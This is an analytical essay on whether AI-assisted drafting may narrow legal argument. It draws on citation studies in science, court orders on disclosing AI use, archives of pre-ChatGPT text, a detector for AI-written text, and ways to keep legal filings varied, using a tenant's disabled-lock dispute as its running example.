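James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, reported a narrowing of science long before language models. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) examined how citations changed as journals moved online. It covered 34 million articles, with citations from 1945 to 2005 and online availability from 1998 to 2005, according to a summary by EASE (2008), an association of science editors. As more issues came online, scientists cited more recent work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles. For each extra year of back issues online,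 the average age of the cited articles fell by about a month, according to The Transmitter's *The evil Internet*.

Evans's explanation was that scientists who leaf through printed journals come across old and loosely related articles, while those who search online go straight to what they need and then follow links that show them which papers are widely cited. Evans concluded that a chief value of print research was "poor indexing", and warned that ideas that don't quickly join the consensus would soon be forgotten.

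Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, disputed this within months. Using more than 27 million papers, they found that citations were spreading out. In 1990, 24% of medical papers accounted for 80% of the citations that papers in the field received within two years. By 2005, that share had risen to 33%. It also rose in the natural and social sciences, but not in the humanities. Their earlier work had also found that scientists were citing older literature.

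However, they didn't include online availability in their analysis, and they acknowledge that their results don't directly disprove an effect of going online. Citations might have spread even faster if journals had stayed print-only. Longer reference lists could also explain some of the spread. Still, if Evans's effect was real, it was too weak to narrow science as a whole.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied what people read on the preprint site arXiv after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began opening more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations. Similarly, authors who started writing with AI cited works that were about 0.38 years newer on average and slightly less cited than those they had cited before.

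The shift toward recent work fits Evans's account. The shift away from famous work contradicts it, and also differs from the tests in which models chose references unaided and favoured well-known papers. Authors may reject some of AI's more obvious suggestions, or use AI to search in ways those tests didn't cover. The data end in June 2024, before AI tools could carry out long literature searches on their own.

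### What carries over to law

AI-assisted writing can become almost universal in a field without an obvious collapse in its range of topics, so a detector flagging nine briefs in ten wouldn't alone show that legal argument had narrowed. The stock phrases in biomedical papers are also a reason for caution when comparing legal documents. If courts adopted a new standard form in 2023, briefs and complaints would look more alike for reasons unrelated to AI.

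Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Courts should expect a similar change. The researchers worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely on the author's reputation instead. If busy judges did the same, they would be less likely to accept an unusual theory from an unknown lawyer, however well the lawyer argued it.

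The studies of research topics apply less well to law, because lawyers work on the disputes their clients bring. A tenants' lawyer can't drop a dispute about door locks for a subject with more data. If legal reasoning narrows, it will narrow within each dispute, as lawyers offer fewer grounds for the same claim. The scientific equivalent would be fewer competing explanations for the same result, but none of these studies counted those explanations.

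The two fields also correct their mistakes differently. Even if every paper on a disease repeats the same theory, one laboratory can run an experiment that contradicts it, and others can repeat the experiment. In law, past rulings are themselves the authority, so a trial judge who thinks an appeals court was wrong about door locks must still apply its ruling. A legislature or a higher court can change the rule, but somebody first has to make the case for changing it.

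Experiments protect science only if someone runs them, and Hao and colleagues fear that questions with little data will go unstudied. They recommend building AI that helps scientists gather new observations as well as analyse old ones. In law, that approach would help with disputed facts, such as how often landlords disable locks, but it wouldn't settle whether a statute about heat and water should cover a disabled lock.

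Scientists also have more reason than lawyers to look for something new, since journals seldom accept a result they have already published. Judges usually welcome an argument that other courts have accepted. The convergence in grant proposals is notable because it happened despite scientists' incentive to be original. Lawyers have less of that incentive, so the same tools could make their arguments converge even more, although nobody has yet compared the two professions.

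## Measures to keep the record varied

Several measures in use or under discussion could help keep legal argument varied, although most have another purpose. Judges who require disclosure of AI use want to stop invented citations, and the scholars who propose a right to human-written data worry mainly about competition between AI companies. The evidence that these measures would preserve variety is therefore mostly indirect.

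### Disclosure orders as labels

Labeling filings drafted by AI would let developers leave them out of training data or give them less weight. Labels would have less effect on which filings lawyers borrow from, because a lawyer who finds a winning argument has little reason to care who drafted it.

The first court orders on generative AI were a poor way to label AI-drafted filings. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, told lawyers to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. The form lawyers sign, the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, puts both alternatives in one sentence, so a signed copy doesn't show which is true.

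Judge Michael Baylson's *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required a plain statement if AI was used "in any way" to prepare a document. Read literally, that could include a spelling checker. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders conflate AI with generative AI. Under such an order, a brief that a lawyer wrote with only a spelling checker could carry the same label as one that ChatGPT wrote in full.

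Some judges decided against requiring disclosure. Judge Fuentes withdrew an early order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, and the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a rule it had proposed. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, lists 688 entries on AI in filings and marks 145 as requiring disclosure, verification or both, and five as prohibiting AI.

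Many of the newer court rules on AI require only verification. In October 2026, New York's courts told lawyers that they must check every citation but need not disclose AI use (The Professions Cloud, *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys*, 2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar rule. According to Mills's *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (2026), Florida's Supreme Court now makes lawyers certify that the authorities they cite exist. These rules don't help model builders find out whether a person or an AI wrote a brief.

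A new Tenth Circuit rule might unintentionally help keep the legal record varied by identifying filings prepared with AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that, from the start of 2027, anyone who files such a document there must certify that a person verified its authorities and quotations. If only AI-assisted filings carry the certificate, it will distinguish them from the rest. But the court can strike a document that breaks the rule or dismiss the appeal, and such severe penalties could reduce variety by making lawyers more cautious about citing unfamiliar cases.

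Other courts ask for disclosure directly. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page under a fixed heading, and the judge may ask which parts AI wrote, according to Yeary (2026), a contributor to the Drug & Device Law blog. Software could easily find such a heading. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2026) requires a similar certificate in all cases before the court. Miami-Dade's state courts have required disclosure since January 2026, according to Benjamin's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*.

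*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), issued by a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to state whether its drafters used generative AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign, and AI-written language counts even if a person later edited it. This is the most useful label because people who didn't use AI must also say so, and a developer therefore wouldn't have to guess what a missing statement means.

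Even this label has large gaps. Judge Wang's order covers only that judge's cases, and its sample statement for non-users only requires them to certify that AI "was not used to draft this filing". A lawyer who got the quiet-enjoyment argument from ChatGPT and then wrote every sentence personally could probably sign it. Nobody is likely to catch a lawyer who hides AI use in an accurate brief. The federal courts' interim guidance doesn't require judges to disclose their own AI use, so judges' opinions, the most influential documents in the record, may carry no label.

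The certificates may be more valuable to researchers, who could compare the arguments in briefs that lawyers certified as AI-assisted with those in other briefs on the same question. This would help fill the gap left by studies of complaints. The two groups of lawyers might differ in other ways, but the comparison wouldn't depend on an AI-text detector.

### Collections from before ChatGPT

The safest evidence that a person wrote a document is its date. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments prize because it contains little radioactivity. They warn that people can easily change the date stamps on online files. The dates of court records are more reliable, because the court's docket shows when each document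 arrived.

Law already has much of the pre-AI collection that other fields might have to build. Harvard's scanned court opinions stop in 2018, the Internet Archive's Supreme Court briefs stop in 2019, and RECAP holds earlier federal filings. The main gap is briefs filed in state trial courts.

Burden and colleagues propose that companies holding large stores of clean data should have to share them with anyone who shows a need, in return for reasonable payment. They worry mainly that established AI companies have old data that newcomers can no longer collect. In the legal field, this duty would matter most if it covered the closed collections of LexisNexis and Westlaw.

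Such data is difficult to get under existing European competition law. A newcomer usually has to show that the holder dominates its market, that refusing access is abusive, and that nothing justifies the refusal. The holder can reply that copyright, trade secrets or privacy prevent it from sharing. Germany added a provision on access to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective.

The proposal also includes a "data trustee", an independent body that would store old data and keep adding text it could verify was written by humans. A central store would be a target for hackers, and someone could deliberately contaminate it. People would also have to trust the trustee for decades. Privacy is a smaller problem for published opinions than for filings, which may describe a tenant's debts or illness.

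The evidence for keeping old text comes from the training experiments, where adding new text to the old slowed or prevented the decline that came from replacing it. In the lock-brief example, though, keeping the old briefs couldn't stop a steady preference for quiet enjoyment from spreading. A developer would also have to correct that preference or give the older briefs extra weight.

Old collections can also help experts who consult earlier work, with almost no extra effort. For example, a lawyer can limit a search to briefs filed before 2023 to see what tenants argued before ChatGPT was available.

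### Whether old text would freeze the law

A model trained only on text from before 2023 would have no information about the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a leading case on deference to government agencies. People with money and lawyers also did the most to shape the record it would be trained on. Cyphert and colleagues already fear that models tie lawyers to past law and its injustices, and a fixed cut-off date seems likely to make both problems worse.

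A developer can avoid much of this by combining the old collection with newer material. Recent statutes and opinions would supply current law, while older briefs would preserve a wider range of arguments. Retrieval could also give the model a 2024 decision without retraining, although a model that had learned the old rule thoroughly might still apply the old rule.

The trustee that Burden and colleagues propose would also collect text written after 2022. They think text from 2024 may be clean enough for training, and that better tools may later remove that year's cruder AI writing. Continued collection matters because a steady supply of human work can keep a minority argument from disappearing, as in the earlier lock-brief example.

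Bias in the old record is harder to address. Adding AI-written text doesn't remove it, since the models learned from much the same record. Old briefs and dissents at least preserve arguments that courts rejected, including arguments for people whom the law treated badly, but no archive can include arguments that people, such as tenants, never had the chance to make.

A collection that admits only human writing could add a bias. In Santa Clara, the Stanford researchers found far more AI use among self-represented people than among lawyers, so excluding AI-assisted complaints would remove most of those filed by self-represented people and keep most of those filed by lawyers. If AI had helped some tenants bring disputes that lawyers wouldn't take, the collection would lose those disputes too.

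The objection is therefore strong against training on an old archive alone, and much weaker against keeping one as part of a larger corpus.

### Finding AI text without labels

To add newer human text, a developer needs some way to recognise it. *SynthSentry* scores batches of documents on three features, namely how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences appear, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Models usually disagree less about AI-written text. The software then calculates how far a batch lies from typical human writing:

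s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

f is the batch's three scores, μ is the average of those scores in human text, and Σ describes how much the scores vary and how closely they move together. Including Σ gives less weight to a feature that varies widely in human writing and avoids double-counting two features that usually rise together. The calculation needs a sample of text from before generative AI, which a preserved collection could also provide.

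In tests on four small models, a randomly chosen AI-written document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These tests used only 12 documents of each kind, and none came from a leading model.

A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean batches of legal contracts wrongly flagged 21%, because the researchers had set it using only 15 documents. When they set it using a separate sample of 100, the rate fell to 4.4%. That rate may not hold for real contracts, which vary more than the template-based ones tested.

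A 4.4% false-positive rate can still do damage where AI text is rare. If 40 of 1,000 batches of filings are AI-written and the software catches 80% of them, it would correctly flag 32 batches and wrongly flag about 42 human-written ones.

Removing too much text can also remove facts the model is supposed to learn. In one small test, AI had written 70% of the training text. Removing up to 60% of the batches did no harm, but removing 75% deleted some of those facts. The test couldn't show any benefit from removing the AI text, because that text had hardly interfered with learning the facts.

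*SynthSentry* also warns that filters may wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language, which is already scarce in training data. Second-language writers contributed the most variety in the metaphor experiment, so a filter that removed their work could make the corpus less varied.

Screening is slow as well. On one processor core, running the three models took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens. A quick first pass that left only borderline batches for the models cut this time by about 62%, and faster hardware would reduce it further.

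### Several models instead of one

Consulting several models could widen what lawyers file and what judges consider. Some courts are instead adopting the same system. Learned Hand, an AI company, sells software that drafts orders and bench memos, which summarise a case for the judge. LawNext (2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use it, and that the company has begun a partnership with the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country. If the software tended to overlook essential services, courts that otherwise decide independently could make the same omission.

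*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing site run by the judiciary, where judges could put the same question to models from several companies. The site would record which model and version gave each answer. Contracts would stop the companies from keeping judges' questions or training on them.

Stanford runs a similar site for nearly 40,000 people. It needs one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, or around a dollar per person. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own model. American judges and court staff have had a shared testing site since January 2025, according to NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). But the tool is based on ChatGPT, with other options to follow, according to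 NCSC's *AI sandbox*.

Ho and Martin want judges to understand the technology and protect confidential work. They show that tools differ in accuracy. In a comparison of ten states' open-meetings laws, Claude Fable 5 gave a more complete and accurate answer than Westlaw's AI tool for at least seven of them. Ho and Martin don't test whether a choice of models produces more arguments.

Access to several models may not be enough to keep the record varied. Hodel and West found that groups of separately trained models deteriorated less than a single model, but the commercial models in Kim and colleagues' study mostly gave the same main argument until someone asked for a range of arguments.

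How judges use the answers also matters. According to Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Judge Kevin Newsom compared several models' readings of a statute in a 2024 case, *United States v. Deleon*, looking for a "common core". Agreement among models is useful evidence of what a phrase ordinarily means, but a judge who looked for a common core among arguments about a door lock would discard the essential-services theory. Nielsen and colleagues recommend software that displays several answers side by side, which would at least keep the unusual one visible.

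Ho and Martin found a related problem when they had a model write questions for judges to ask at a hearing. An issue that took up half of the briefs also took up about half the questions, but judges often ask about what the parties avoided. If the tenant's brief never mentioned essential services, the model would probably not raise them either.

Tools that search for everything relevant may keep the record more varied than tools that search for the best answer. Justice Stephen Breyer's 2010 dissent included a 43-page list of federal offices whose holders had a certain protection from dismissal. STARA, a Stanford system for searching statutes, recovered 93% of the list in under an hour and found at least eight more offices that plausibly belonged on it. One of the provisions not on Breyer's list protected the head of a housing finance agency, and the Supreme Court later struck it down. A similar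 search for every statute on tenants' services could lead a lawyer to the heat-and-water provision without anyone having to think of it first.

### Writing the argument first

A lawyer can also work out a theory of the case before consulting a model. This requires no new software, and it changes the filings that later serve as training data and reference material.

One reason for this habit is anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgment even if it is arbitrary. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory sentencing experiment with judges and students in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. A lawyer who sees the quiet enjoyment argument first may similarly find it harder to think of others, although choosing a number is a simpler task than finding an argument.

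Deciding first isn't enough if the model still supplies the reasons. Nielsen and colleagues also describe a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges chose an outcome and then asked a model to justify it. Because the model's reasons always supported their decisions, the judges could easily overlook errors in those reasons. To get the benefit of working alone, a lawyer would therefore need to write down her own grounds for the claim as well as the result she wants.

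The metaphor experiment gives some support for this division of work, since the second-language writers who used AI only to refine their own ideas still produced varied work. That result concerns what people used AI for, and the order in which they used it may matter less.

Courts can enforce such habits only in limited settings. Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that a federal judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions at a hearing and barred the practice in her courtroom. Judges cannot watch lawyers draft briefs. A law firm could ask for a short list of possible grounds before anyone opens a model, but a lawyer on a flat fee would get no extra pay for the time this takes.

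A tenant without a lawyer can describe what happened in her own words before asking a model to draft a complaint, even if she has no legal theory. If she mentions that she spent a January night outside because her front door wouldn't open, a model, a judge or a legal-aid lawyer is more likely to see why a working lock might be an essential service.
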